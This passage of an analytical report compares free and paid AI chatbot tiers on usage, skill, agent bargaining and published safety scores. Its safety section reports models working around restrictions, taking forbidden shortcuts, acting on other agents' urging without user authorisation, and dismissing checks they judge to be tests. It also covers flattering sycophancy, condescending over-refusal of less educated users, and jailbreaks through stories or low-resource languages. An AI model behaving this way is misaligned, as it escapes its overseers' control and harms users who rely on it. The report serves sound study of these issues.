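Which case is stronger depends on the task. For questions and short pieces of writing, the evidence suggests that the gap is small and closes within months, since Luna's error rate was close to Sol's and free users can ask as much as they like. For long tasks that an agent does alone, the gap looks likely to last, because every hour of such work uses substantial computing power and OpenAI limits it even for subscribers. No one has yet published a test that would settle the question by running the same long tasks every few months on the free default and the best paid plan, and recording both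 the difference in results and how long the free model takes to catch up.

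## How people with the same access use AI differently

Two people on the same $20 plan can get very different amounts of help from the same model. One might have it reword emails, while the other gives it a year of sales records and asks which customers are about to leave. Internet researchers explained similar differences in internet use by skill and social position. Differences among AI users are harder to explain because users also have different models, and those who pay for a better one may have differed from everyone else before they subscribed.

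### What people use a free chatbot for

Microsoft offered its free chatbot, Bing Copilot, in more than 200 countries and territories, which makes it useful for studying differences in use. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) analysed about 687,000 conversations from 54,841 users between April and September 2024. They sampled up to 250 users per country and up to 20 conversations per user, and excluded people with fewer than five conversations to focus on regular users. A language model sorted each conversation into schooling, paid work, household tasks, personal care or leisure. It agreed with one of two human reviewers on 74% of a test set, and the reviewers agreed with each other on 70%. The categories are rough, but the model applied them about as well as a person would.

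In two-thirds of countries, most users came to Copilot mainly for schooling, and this was more common in poorer countries. Daepp and Slaughter calculated the rank correlation between countries' income and each type of use, which is 1 if the two rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It was −0.64 for schooling, −0.38 for paid work and 0.69 for leisure. Classic studies of the internet had found nearly the opposite, with less advantaged people using it more for entertainment and advantaged people using it more for learning and getting things done.

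The contradiction may be smaller than it looks, because the internet studies mostly compared people within a country, while this one compares countries. In a poor country, someone who used a chatbot regularly in 2024 was probably a student or office worker with a good connection, and so better off than most people there. If that is right, the result fits the older research, since privileged people were again using a new technology for study and work.

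Daepp and Slaughter suggest that students may adopt AI first, that needs may differ between countries, or that professionals in richer countries may already have moved to paid services. The last explanation is the most relevant to price tiers, but it can explain only part of the data. Roughly 5% of ChatGPT users pay. Suppose 25 of every 100 users in a rich country would use a free chatbot mainly for work, and five of those 25 leave for a paid one. Work is then the main use for 20 of the remaining 95, or 21%, a drop of only four points. Accounts provided by employers would draw away more people. But when professionals leave, students make up a larger share of the remaining users, so schooling should look more common in rich countries, when in fact it was less common.

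Early adoption is a better explanation. Anthropic (2026) also found that people in poorer countries sometimes use its Claude models for more complex work, which it attributes to the technical early adopters who still dominate there. The mix of uses changes as casual users arrive. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal conversations on Claude's consumer site rose from 35% to 42% of the total and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, although winter holidays account for some of the drop in coursework.

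If so, the emphasis on schooling in poorer countries should fade as use spreads there. The companies' data conflict on whether this is happening. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that messages per person grew faster in parts of Latin America, Africa and Oceania than elsewhere in the second quarter of 2026. Claude's use became slightly more concentrated, with the top 20 countries' share of use per person rising from 45% to 48%. Claude may be further behind in poorer countries, or its tighter free limits may matter more there.

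### The cost of speaking the wrong language

A free chatbot is little use to someone whose language it handles badly. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much this reduces the number of AI users. A *low-resource language* has little digital text for models to learn from. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, classified 147 countries by dominant language and compared the company's estimates of the share of working-age people who use AI. In 2025 the share was 9.9% in low-resource-language countries and 21.3% elsewhere.

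Much of that difference arises because the low-resource countries also tend to be poorer and less connected. To isolate the effect of language, Misra and colleagues weighted each comparison country by how closely it resembled the low-resource countries in income, electricity supply, internet access and age structure, so Germany, for example, counts for very little. They then fitted a regression that predicted the share of AI users from those four characteristics and the language label, and used it to estimate what the share would be in the low-resource countries if only the label changed. The estimate was 12.1%, compared with an actual 10.0%.

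This 2.1-point gap is 21% of the actual share, hence the summary "20% fewer users". It is 17% of the predicted 12.1%. Either way, language accounts for less than a fifth of the raw gap.

The estimate is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 38%, the weighting left the equivalent of only about 21 comparison countries, and two of the four methods gave intervals that just included zero. Misra and colleagues did not control for schooling or literacy, which also affect who can use a chatbot. Some labels are odd, with Ivory Coast counted as low-resource and Benin as high-resource although French is the official language of both. But other labelling rules gave similar or larger effects. The gap did not change significantly between 2024 and 2025.

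Many users get around the problem by writing in English. In Africa, Asia and Oceania, Daepp and Slaughter found more people using Copilot mainly in English than they would expect from the number who know the language. Most other languages were rarely used unless models scored about 65 or more in them on MMLU-ProX, a set of exam questions in many languages. Models averaged 41 in African languages. Poor performance may have pushed people into English, but early adopters were also more likely than their neighbours to have been taught in English at school.

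Models have improved in many languages since 2024, but developers' effort is still uneven. For *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) counted the models available for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, had as many as Igbo, with about 31 million. Because these counts measure investment, they may understate how well a large commercial chatbot handles Igbo.

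### Who pays, and for what

In the United States, people's incomes are linked to which company's AI they use as well as which plan they have. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed about 5,000 adults in March and April 2026 on which AI services they had used in the past week. All six services below have free versions.

| Weekly users of | Household income of $100,000 or more | Under $50,000 |
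|---|---|---|
| Claude | 80% | 6% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 64% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 60% | 17% |
| Grok | 56% | 22% |
| Google Gemini | 56% | 20% |
| Meta AI | 37% | 32% |
| All US adults | 50% | 24% |

The Claude figures come from only 201 users, but even the low end of the 90% confidence interval for its richest group is 75%. A study that compared Claude with Meta AI would therefore also be comparing richer people with poorer ones, regardless of how the models differed.

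Income is less closely tied to paying for AI than this table might suggest. Consumer Edge's *AI goes mainstream as adoption doubles yet the income spread widens*, which uses card-spending data, found that few people in any income group paid in early 2026: 2.4% to 3.7% of consumers in each group below $150,000, and about 5% of consumers with higher incomes. These figures exclude accounts that employers buy, and according to Ipsos, a third of people who use AI for work have such an account.

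People on different plans also use AI for different things. In Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026), 38% of employed people on free plans used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks. The share was 58% among those who paid for their own plan and 76% among those whose employer paid. A better model may encourage work use, but people who need AI for work also have more reason to subscribe, and Epoch AI could not tell whether the subscription or the work use came first.

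Income seems to matter much less once people have adopted AI. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, a Phoenix Center analysis of Census Bureau data on 7,209 adults, found that income and education predicted whether people used AI. Among users, the range of uses depended mainly on education and age and hardly at all on income. Van Dijk and Hacker's Dutch data on computer owners showed a similar pattern.

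### Skill within one plan

Use varies widely even among people with the same subscription. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reports that a ChatGPT Plus subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber, and almost three times as many per message. Among active Enterprise users, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning, even though they had access to both.

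Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages, ahead of many wealthier countries. Selection probably explains much of this. In those countries $20 is a large part of a monthly income, so few people will pay it without a demanding use in mind. OpenAI makes the same point in its note on method. *How India uses ChatGPT*, also from OpenAI, suggests that paying users in India have already closed much of the gap between what AI can do and what people do with it. That finding does not cover most Indian users, who do not pay.

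Reasoning tokens are also a poor measure of benefit, since a confused question can take more computing than a precise one. *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, from heise online, objects that OpenAI equates heavier use of reasoning with productivity, and that OpenAI gains from heavier use.

Anthropic came closer to measuring skill. Using conversations from February 2026, it compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users, and had Claude judge whether each conversation succeeded. The experienced users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. They might have brought easier tasks, so Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, which reduced the difference to 3 points. When it also held the model, type of use and country constant, the difference was 4 points.

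Practice may explain this, but early users may also have been more capable from the start, and people who got poor results may have left before February. Choosing the right model is also part of the skill, because subscribers who don't know when a stronger model helps get less for the same money. Paying Claude users can pick any model, and they chose Opus, the most capable, for 55% of computing tasks and 45% of educational ones.

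### A cheap tutor and an expensive one

Researchers can find out what the model itself contributes by putting the same question to two models. *FairTutor* (Xu, 2026) did this with 50 invented school questions. The cheap tutor was Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and the premium one was OpenAI's GPT-5, which also graded the replies from 1 to 5.

The cheap tutor scored 4.40 and the premium one 4.87. They differed by only 0.32 points on correctness but by a full point on *scaffolding*, which means helping a student reason instead of giving the answer. When a student asked for a whole essay comparing two novels, the cheap tutor wrote far too much of it, including quotations and page numbers that it had probably made up. A student in a hurry might prefer that reply.

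The gap shrank from 0.47 to 0.28 when another model, DeepSeek-V4, graded the same replies, so part of it may be due to GPT-5 giving higher grades to its own style. Qwen3-8B is also much weaker than ChatGPT's current free models, so the gap between today's free and paid tutors is probably smaller. Xu did not measure whether anyone learned more.

A school that cannot afford the premium model for every question could use a *router*, a program that assigns each question to a model. Xu's simplest router sent the 17 hard questions to GPT-5 and the rest to Qwen3-8B.

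| System | Average quality | Replies within half a point of premium | Cost relative to premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 4.40 | 78% | 0.8% |
| Router by difficulty | 4.54 | 72% | 40% |
| FairTutor | 4.76 | 92% | 28% |
| Premium model only | 4.87 | 100% | 100% |

The router raised the average, but fewer replies came close to premium quality. A few large improvements on hard questions can outweigh many small losses elsewhere. Xu attributes the losses to the easy and medium questions, which the router sent to the cheap model without checking the replies. A school that looked only at the average would not notice the students who got worse replies.

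The principle is sound, but these numbers are weak evidence for it. The fall from 78% to 72% is a difference of three questions. Qwen3-8B answered the easy and medium questions in both systems, so the differences there are presumably chance variation between replies. One hard question dropped out of the near-premium group even though GPT-5 had answered it. The scores as a whole also became less spread out, with the standard deviation falling from about 0.57 to 0.43.

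Xu's system, FairTutor, checks each reply from a cheap model, has that model rewrite weak ones, and sends a question to GPT-5 only if the rewrite also fails. It used GPT-5 for 18% of questions. With a stricter pass mark, every reply scored within half a point of the premium service at about a third of the cost. Much of the gap between cheap and expensive tutoring therefore depends on how a company designs its cheap service.

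### Agents that bargain for people

A student who gets a weak answer from an AI can at least read it, but someone who sends an AI agent to negotiate may see only the final price. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) use the term *agentic inequality* for differences in power and outcomes that arise because some people have more or better agents than others.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) compared AI models in trades of real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and how their agent should behave. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then haggled in an office chat channel without further human input. Anthropic ran the market four times, and people exchanged the goods from one run. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude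 Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead, and Anthropic did not tell them which they had. Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, income and skill cannot explain the differences in results between them.

The p-value below is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model made no difference.

| Outcome | With Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
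| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with deals, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The average price was about $20, so the better model was worth 12% to 13% per item to a buyer or a seller. In an extreme case, the same seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. The estimated price effects may be somewhat too large, because Opus agents may have found better opportunities as well as bargained harder.

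Anthropic concludes that the people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. Before revealing the models, it asked participants to rank their results from all four runs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku one, a split that could easily be due to chance. Participants also rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was neutral. But 28 people are too few to rule out that many noticed something. The fairness scale ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other, so if those parties were the buyer and the seller, complaints from Haiku users on opposite sides would have cancelled out in the average. An ordinary customer would find a disadvantage harder to notice than these participants did, because she would have no other result to compare hers with.

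The difference was smaller in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which simulated consumer purchases. Buyers with weaker agents paid roughly 2% more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's. Anthropic's market may have left more to bargain over because used goods have no standard price. At 2%, a household whose agents negotiated $12,000 of purchases a year would still lose about $240, the annual price of a $20-a-month subscription.

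Instructions made little difference in *Project Deal*. People who told their agents to bargain hard did not sell more items or pay less, and their higher selling prices came almost entirely from higher asking prices. But everyone in the experiment worked for an AI company, so their skill with AI probably varied less than the public's. *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) found significant variation in "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues the user's own goals.

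People can also lose the benefit of a strong model by overruling it. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people bargained in groups of three with help from the same model, which either served as an adviser or coach and left the decisions to them, or negotiated for them as a delegate. The model's proposals created more total value for the group than the ones people wrote themselves, but people with an adviser or coach often changed or ignored its suggestions. Groups did better with delegates because nobody overruled the model.

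### Model, skill or selection

Nobody has measured all three influences in the same people. That would require giving randomly chosen free users a paid plan, and training a random half of those who got it and of those who didn't. Without such a study, the answer depends on which gap one means.

Free and paying users probably use AI differently mostly because different kinds of people end up on each plan. People with demanding jobs, or with employers who pay, tend to have the better plans, and Pakistani subscribers show how strongly a price can filter for serious users. A company that compares its subscribers with its free users will therefore overstate the subscription's effect on them.

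The random assignment in *Project Deal* shows that the model matters most when an agent acts alone. Skill can matter more when the user stays involved. Anthropic's estimate of 3 to 5 points may overstate the effect of practice, since early users were unusual. It may also understate the effect of skill in general, because time since sign-up is a crude measure of ability.

Which version people choose may depend on whether they can tell how well it performs. Someone who cannot tell that her agent bargains badly has little reason to pay for a better one, even if it would earn back its price. Some people who seem to have chosen the free version may not know what they lose by using it.

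## Safety behaviour of the free and the paid model

If safeguards are a benefit like any other, digital divide theory predicts that the free model will be less safe than the paid one. ChatGPT allows a fairly direct test, because OpenAI publishes safety scores for both Luna, the free default since August 2026, and Sol, the subscribers' model. It publishes them in *system cards*, documents that describe how an AI company tested a new model. The scores partly support the prediction for medical advice but not for spotting distress. For harmful requests, they support it only when someone is trying to get the model to break its rules.

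### How OpenAI produces the scores

For *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card, OpenAI assembled conversations that resemble difficult ones from real use, concentrating on cases that its existing models handled badly. A grader checked each new model's replies, and the score is the share that did not break OpenAI's content policy. The grader is a language model, according to OpenAI's description of similar tests in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A score of 0.914 for sexual content therefore means that 8.6% of replies to these difficult prompts broke the policy. The share would be much lower in everyday use.

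OpenAI ran these tests with its system-level safeguards switched off, so the scores reflect only the behaviour trained into each model. This is suitable for comparing the models, but the products people use also have filters, which could hide a difference between the models or create one between the products.

It also ran them at the lowest reasoning setting, because most ChatGPT replies use it. Subscribers can choose a higher setting with a slider (Help Net Security, *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users*, 2026), and free users have the Think button. The scores may not hold for either group when the model reasons for longer.

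A high score is not always good for the user. A model that refused every request would score a perfect 1.000, because the test does not penalise unhelpfulness. A higher score on gore may mean that a model's users are better protected from disturbing text, or that it refuses more requests from a war novelist.

### An almost even split

These are the August scores for content that OpenAI's policy forbids.

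| Category | Sol (paid) | Luna (free) |
|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Extremism | 0.906 | 0.925 |
| Hate | 0.982 | 0.965 |
| Self-harm | 0.934 | 0.932 |
| Gore | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| Sexual content | 0.914 | 0.974 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.922 | 0.966 |

Each model is ahead in four categories. OpenAI also published six scores for replies to users under 18, four for prompts that include an image, and three for long conversations with simulated users in distress. Across all 21 scores, Sol is ahead in 11 and Luna in 10.

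The long conversations are the best test of whether a model misses signs of distress, because a model can start well and get worse as the user pushes it. On mental health, Sol scored 0.981 and Luna 0.977. On self-harm, Sol scored 0.901 and Luna 0.911, both below the 0.967 scored by the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that all users had shared. OpenAI says it saw no increase in bad replies when it tried Sol on real users, and that it will investigate why that result disagrees with the test scores.

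The two models differ most on gore and sexual content, where the free model did better. OpenAI found Sol significantly worse than its predecessor on both, and added a filter to keep graphic erotic text from reaching users. It did not test whether the differences between Sol and Luna are significant, and it did not publish the number of prompts. The six-point difference on sexual content could be due to chance if each model was given 100 prompts, which would make the margin of error about 6.3 points, but would probably not be if each was given 400, which would make it about 3.2 points.

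Some indirect evidence suggests that the scores change little when the test is repeated. When OpenAI reported scores for the August version of Luna again in October, they had moved by only 0.002 on gore and 0.003 on sexual content. A different selection of prompts might change the scores more.

### Accuracy and medical advice

The paid model has a clearer advantage on accuracy. OpenAI measured factual errors on three sets of prompts: ordinary conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations where users had reported an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The last three rows below show errors relative to GPT-5.5 Instant, which is set at 100, so lower is better. The other rows show scores out of 100 on HealthBench, OpenAI's family of medical tests, where higher is better.

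| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant | Sol (paid) | Luna (free) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 51.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 22.9 | 31.4 | 28.7 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.7 | 95.5 | 94.8 |
| HealthBench Professional | 38.4 | 54.0 | 44.1 |
| Errors, medical, legal and financial | 100 | About 40 | Under 40 |
| Errors, fact-heavy conversations | 100 | About 40 | About 70 |
| Errors, conversations users had flagged | 100 | About 40 | About 70 |

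Luna comes closest to Sol on the high-stakes questions, which OpenAI emphasised when it announced the models. On those questions, the share of replies with at least one error was about a fifth higher for Luna than for Sol.

The gap is much wider on the other two sets. Luna's error rate is about 70 on this scale and Sol's is about 40, so Luna makes roughly 75% more errors. The small gap on high-stakes questions therefore does not reliably indicate the gap on ordinary ones.

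In medicine, the gap is larger for clinicians' tasks than for health questions in general. Sol leads by less than two points on HealthBench, which grades replies to many kinds of health questions, and by almost ten on HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' tasks. Someone asking whether two medicines are safe together probably loses little by using the free model, but a nurse in a rural clinic who relies on a free account for help with a difficult case may lose much more.

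It is unclear whether free users' medical answers improved in August. In June, OpenAI said that the free default performed about as well on health questions as its frontier Thinking models (Çıtak, 2026). GPT-5.5, the large model of that generation, scored 51.8 on HealthBench Professional in a later OpenAI test. If the June default's score was close to that, Luna's 44.1 was lower. OpenAI's August health results list GPT-5.5 Instant at 38.4 but have no separate entry for the June version, so they don't show whether Luna improved on it.

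How a company runs a model may also matter as much as which model it is. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 versions of Sol and Luna for developers and for its Work and Codex tools. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both scored 60.8 on HealthBench Professional, and Luna was about a point ahead on the general HealthBench. Astra, the largest model, scored 64.7. The version of GPT-6 Luna that free users got in their chats in October scored 48.2. OpenAI probably let the September versions reason for longer, though it had also changed the model in between. Free users' disadvantage in medicine may come more from the computing time OpenAI allots to a reply than from the limits of a small model.

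Length complicates these scores too. A longer reply has more chances to include something the grader rewards, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional for every 500 characters beyond 2,000:

adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了*, a Chinese article on the October results, reports that Luna's average reply grew from 2,920 to 5,289 characters. Its raw score rose from 46.8 to 57.8, but the formula takes almost 10 points off the new score, leaving a gain of about four. Free users get somewhat better medical content in replies nearly twice as long.

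### The October decline

GPT-6 replaced GPT-5.6 in ordinary chat on 7 and 8 October. The scores below come from the card OpenAI published with it, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

| Test | Sol (paid) | Luna (free) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.896 | 0.901 |
| Emotional reliance, users under 18 | 0.770 | 0.734 |
| Indirect prompt injections resisted | 97.13% | 95.80% |
| Restrictions bypassed (lower is better) | 28% | 15.9% |

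The test of emotional reliance checks whether a model encourages a teenager to depend on it for emotional support. In August, the subscribers' model, Sol, scored 0.921 and the free model, Luna, scored 0.927. Within two months, the share of replies that failed rose from 8% to 23% for subscribers and from 7% to 27% for free users. The score for free users was then 0.036 lower than for subscribers, a small gap compared with the drop in both scores.

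华尔街见闻 also lists significant declines for both models on self-harm, and for Luna on gore (from 0.867 to 0.812) and sexual content (from 0.971 to 0.899). In the tests for under-18s, both models scored lower on sexual content and age-restricted goods, and Luna also scored lower on gore.

OpenAI attributes the decline to the new models being more willing to answer informational questions about sensitive subjects. Its staff reviewed the replies that broke the rules and judged most of them low in severity, and its extra classifiers block some content for teenagers. This explanation is plausible for sexual content and gore, since a factual answer about anatomy or a battlefield injury may or may not break a policy. It explains the result on emotional reliance less well, because a model that acts as a substitute for a friend is not giving information. The September versions of GPT-6 had improved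 on most of the teenage tests, so the decline seems to have come with the changes OpenAI made for chat.

An outside assessment of teenagers' safety was harsher than OpenAI's own scores. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that on 8 October Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, gave the product that rating after finding that it failed in five key areas. GPT-6 had only just begun to reach users, so the group had almost certainly tested the earlier models, which had the better scores. It also tested the finished product, so good results on a company's own prompts do not guarantee a safe service, even with the filters switched on.

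OpenAI's latest scores covering both the free and the paid chat model are for October. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, covers only Astra and Sol, which free users do not have.

### Models that act for the user

The last two rows of the October table concern models that take actions as well as talk. A *prompt injection* is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the model will obey it. In *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, 鲍 reported that Luna resisted 95.80% of these attacks and Sol 97.13%. The attacks therefore succeeded 4.20% of the time against Luna and 2.87% against Sol, so Luna failed nearly 1.5 times as often. Over ten independent attacks, the chance that at least one would succeed is 35% with Luna and 25% with Sol. OpenAI generated these attacks with an automated system that it built to find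 weaknesses, so most users will meet fewer and cruder ones.

The free model obeyed restrictions more often than the paid one. OpenAI gave the models tasks obstructed by a warning or an access limit and counted how often they worked around it. Sol did so in 28% of cases and Luna in 15.9%, down from 34% and 27% for the GPT-5.6 versions. Astra, which costs the most to run, did so in 17.4% in September, so the rate does not rise steadily with size or price.

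Earlier tests show the same tendency more strongly. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 models very hard hacking exercises in which a forbidden shortcut was available. Sol tried to take it 59.6% of the time and Luna 19.7%. In another test, the September models could find a message board where what appeared to be other agents urged them to do things their users had not allowed. GPT-6 Sol carried out an unauthorised action in 11% of the runs in which it found the board, and Luna never did.

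One possible reason is that a weaker model gives up sooner, while a stronger one keeps looking for a way to finish the task. If so, the free user gets a more obedient agent partly because it is less capable. The results also come from models working at maximum effort without OpenAI's controls, conditions far from those of an ordinary chat. OpenAI adds that its models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and sometimes dismiss a restriction on the grounds that the environment is artificial, so OpenAI is unsure how well the rates predict real behaviour.

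### Under deliberate attack

So far the free model has been about as reliable as the paid one at declining harmful requests. The two differ more on *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get round a model's training, for example by putting a forbidden question inside a story. OpenAI tested the September versions of GPT-6 on a fixed set of jailbreaks. The table gives the percentage that each model resisted, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

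| Subject of the request | Luna | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 73.8 (69.1–77.9) | 85.8 (81.8–88.9) | 97.3 (95.6–98.7) |
| Biology, severe | 73.0 (68.3–77.2) | 81.3 (77.0–84.9) | 98.2 (96.8–99.5) |
| Violence, moderate | 77.0 (72.5–81.0) | 89.5 (86.0–92.2) | 94.7 (92.5–96.8) |
| Violence, severe | 89.3 (85.7–92.0) | 90.5 (87.1–93.1) | 98.3 (96.9–99.5) |
| Hacking | 87.5 (83.8–90.5) | 79.8 (75.4–83.5) | 91.5 (88.4–94.4) |

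In high-risk biology and moderate violence, resistance rises with model price, and the intervals for Sol and Luna do not overlap. In severe biology, the intervals barely overlap. This is the best evidence for the prediction that cheaper models comply with more harmful requests. Hacking is the exception, as Luna is more resistant than Sol.

OpenAI attributes some of Luna's higher scores to a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. That would make Luna more restrictive for honest users but still easier for a determined attacker to break. The difference for honest users looks small, at least in biology, where Luna refused 4.2% of harmless questions in a separate test and Sol refused 3.6%.

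A model's release date again mattered more than its tier. GPT-5.6 Sol, which subscribers still had in their chats in September, resisted 5.8% of the high-risk biology jailbreaks, while October's new free model resisted 73.8%. This exaggerates the progress, because OpenAI built the test from prompts designed to defeat its older models. But even if the real gain were much smaller, free users in October would still have a more robust model than subscribers had in September. Against attackers who adapt over several messages, the October chat versions did slightly worse than the September ones, though the intervals mostly overlapped.

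### Small and large models at other companies

Other companies' documents are less useful for comparing tiers. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, in October 2025. It reported that an automated assessment had found significantly less misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users, in Haiku than in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, and called Haiku its safest model by that measure. This agrees with OpenAI's results on restrictions, but it compares models by size rather than price, since Anthropic's free users had the mid-sized model by default.

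Google's model cards usually compare a new model with its predecessor in the same size class. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, broke the company's text guidelines 4.1% more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash, and attributed part of the increase to false alarms. This comparison shows whether Flash became safer, but not whether it was safer than Gemini Pro, which subscribers used more. Each company also writes its own policy and prompts, so nobody can use these documents to rank Luna against Claude or Gemini.

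### When paying meant keeping the older model

In 2025 many ChatGPT subscribers paid to keep using an older model, GPT-4o, whereas all of these comparisons are based on subscribers using the newer or stronger model. GPT-4o had been the default for both free and paying users. That spring an update made it flatter people and agree with them even when they expressed destructive feelings, including thoughts of suicide, and OpenAI withdrew the update. The Decoder reported that people who formed strong attachments to the chatbot, or who regarded it as a friend, seemed especially vulnerable.

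When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to the old model and found the new one cold. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, but only for paying users, and it made GPT-5 warmer for everyone else.

OpenAI's scores do not show that free users were safer as a result in the first two months. The version of GPT-5 that was the default in mid-August scored 0.507 on a new test of emotional reliance, failing about half of the hard prompts. It scored 0.273 on a test of replies to people who might be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania, failing nearly three-quarters. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4o's scores beside them, so the most important comparison, between GPT-5 and GPT-4o, is missing.

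On 3 October OpenAI updated the default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts, and the two scores rose to 0.976 and 0.926. After that, free users had a default that did much better on these tests, while subscribers could still choose GPT-4o. According to *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, however, OpenAI had begun to send sensitive conversations that started on other models to safer ones. Subscribers who chose GPT-4o for its warmth could therefore get replies from a different model when they were most upset.

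OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its count only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Until then, subscribers could keep using it, while free users had to accept the model OpenAI chose for them. Some subscribers kept a companion they valued, and others may have kept one that was bad for them.

### The same model with different users

Two people can also get different treatment from the same model. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Before each question they placed a short biography of an invented user, varying the user's education, command of English and country. The questions stayed the same, so any difference in the answers came from the biography.

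The models were less accurate for users with less education or weaker English, and the drop was largest for users with both. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of questions from less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.6% when no user biography was given. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of those sent to less educated users, compared with under 1% for highly educated users. Refusing these users' ordinary questions did not improve safety.

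Few users give a chatbot their biography, so the experiment probably overstates the effect in a first conversation. It is more realistic for chatbots that remember earlier conversations, because these can build a similar description without the user noticing. Models also respond to subtler cues. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), Li, Chen and Saphra found that GPT-3.5's refusals varied with users' stated age, gender and ethnicity, and even with their favourite American football team.

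Writing in another language can also make a model refuse too little. For *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful requests into languages with little digital text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but with 79% in at least one of several such languages. Safety training had concentrated on English and carried over poorly to these languages. A Zulu speaker in crisis might therefore have had less protection than an English speaker with the same account.

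In 2025 an international network of government AI institutes tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. The strength of the safeguards still varied with the language and the type of harm. The institutes also compared language models with human reviewers as graders, and found that the models' reliability also varied with both.

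None of these experiments covers Sol or Luna, and the models from 2023 and 2024 are out of date, so their rates should not be applied to today's ChatGPT. But they do reveal a gap in OpenAI's August card, which doesn't break down scores by language or by the user's apparent education. The free model could match the paid one on all 21 averages while treating some of its users much worse than others. If the graders are also less reliable outside English, even a breakdown by language could miss some of the difference.

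## Monitoring, data retention and account controls by plan

Users' messages pass through the filters and monitors that OpenAI left out of its tests, and the company may then store a message, show it to a reviewer or close the account because of it. Someone who asks a chatbot how criminals broke into a hospital's computers could be a nurse who read the news, the hospital's security officer or another criminal. How the company handles the message depends on its content, the model and the type of account.

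### The first check

Classifiers check both the user's message and the model's reply. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. These checks also cover customers with *zero data retention*, a contract term under which the provider does not store their inputs and outputs. Anthropic applies real-time classifiers to all traffic under *Covered Models*, its rules for its most capable models. OpenAI also checks each interaction of its zero-retention customers, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

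This check is stricter for some models than for others. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, the hacking safeguards for Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that this would hinder honest users and added a button that lets them retry a blocked request on a weaker model. The hospital's security officer could therefore be blocked more often on the better model she pays for than on a weaker one.

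The same card lists new *activation classifiers* for Sol and for Terra, a mid-priced model, but not for Luna. These classifiers monitor the model's internal calculations as it writes and can stop an answer partway through.

### Looking across conversations

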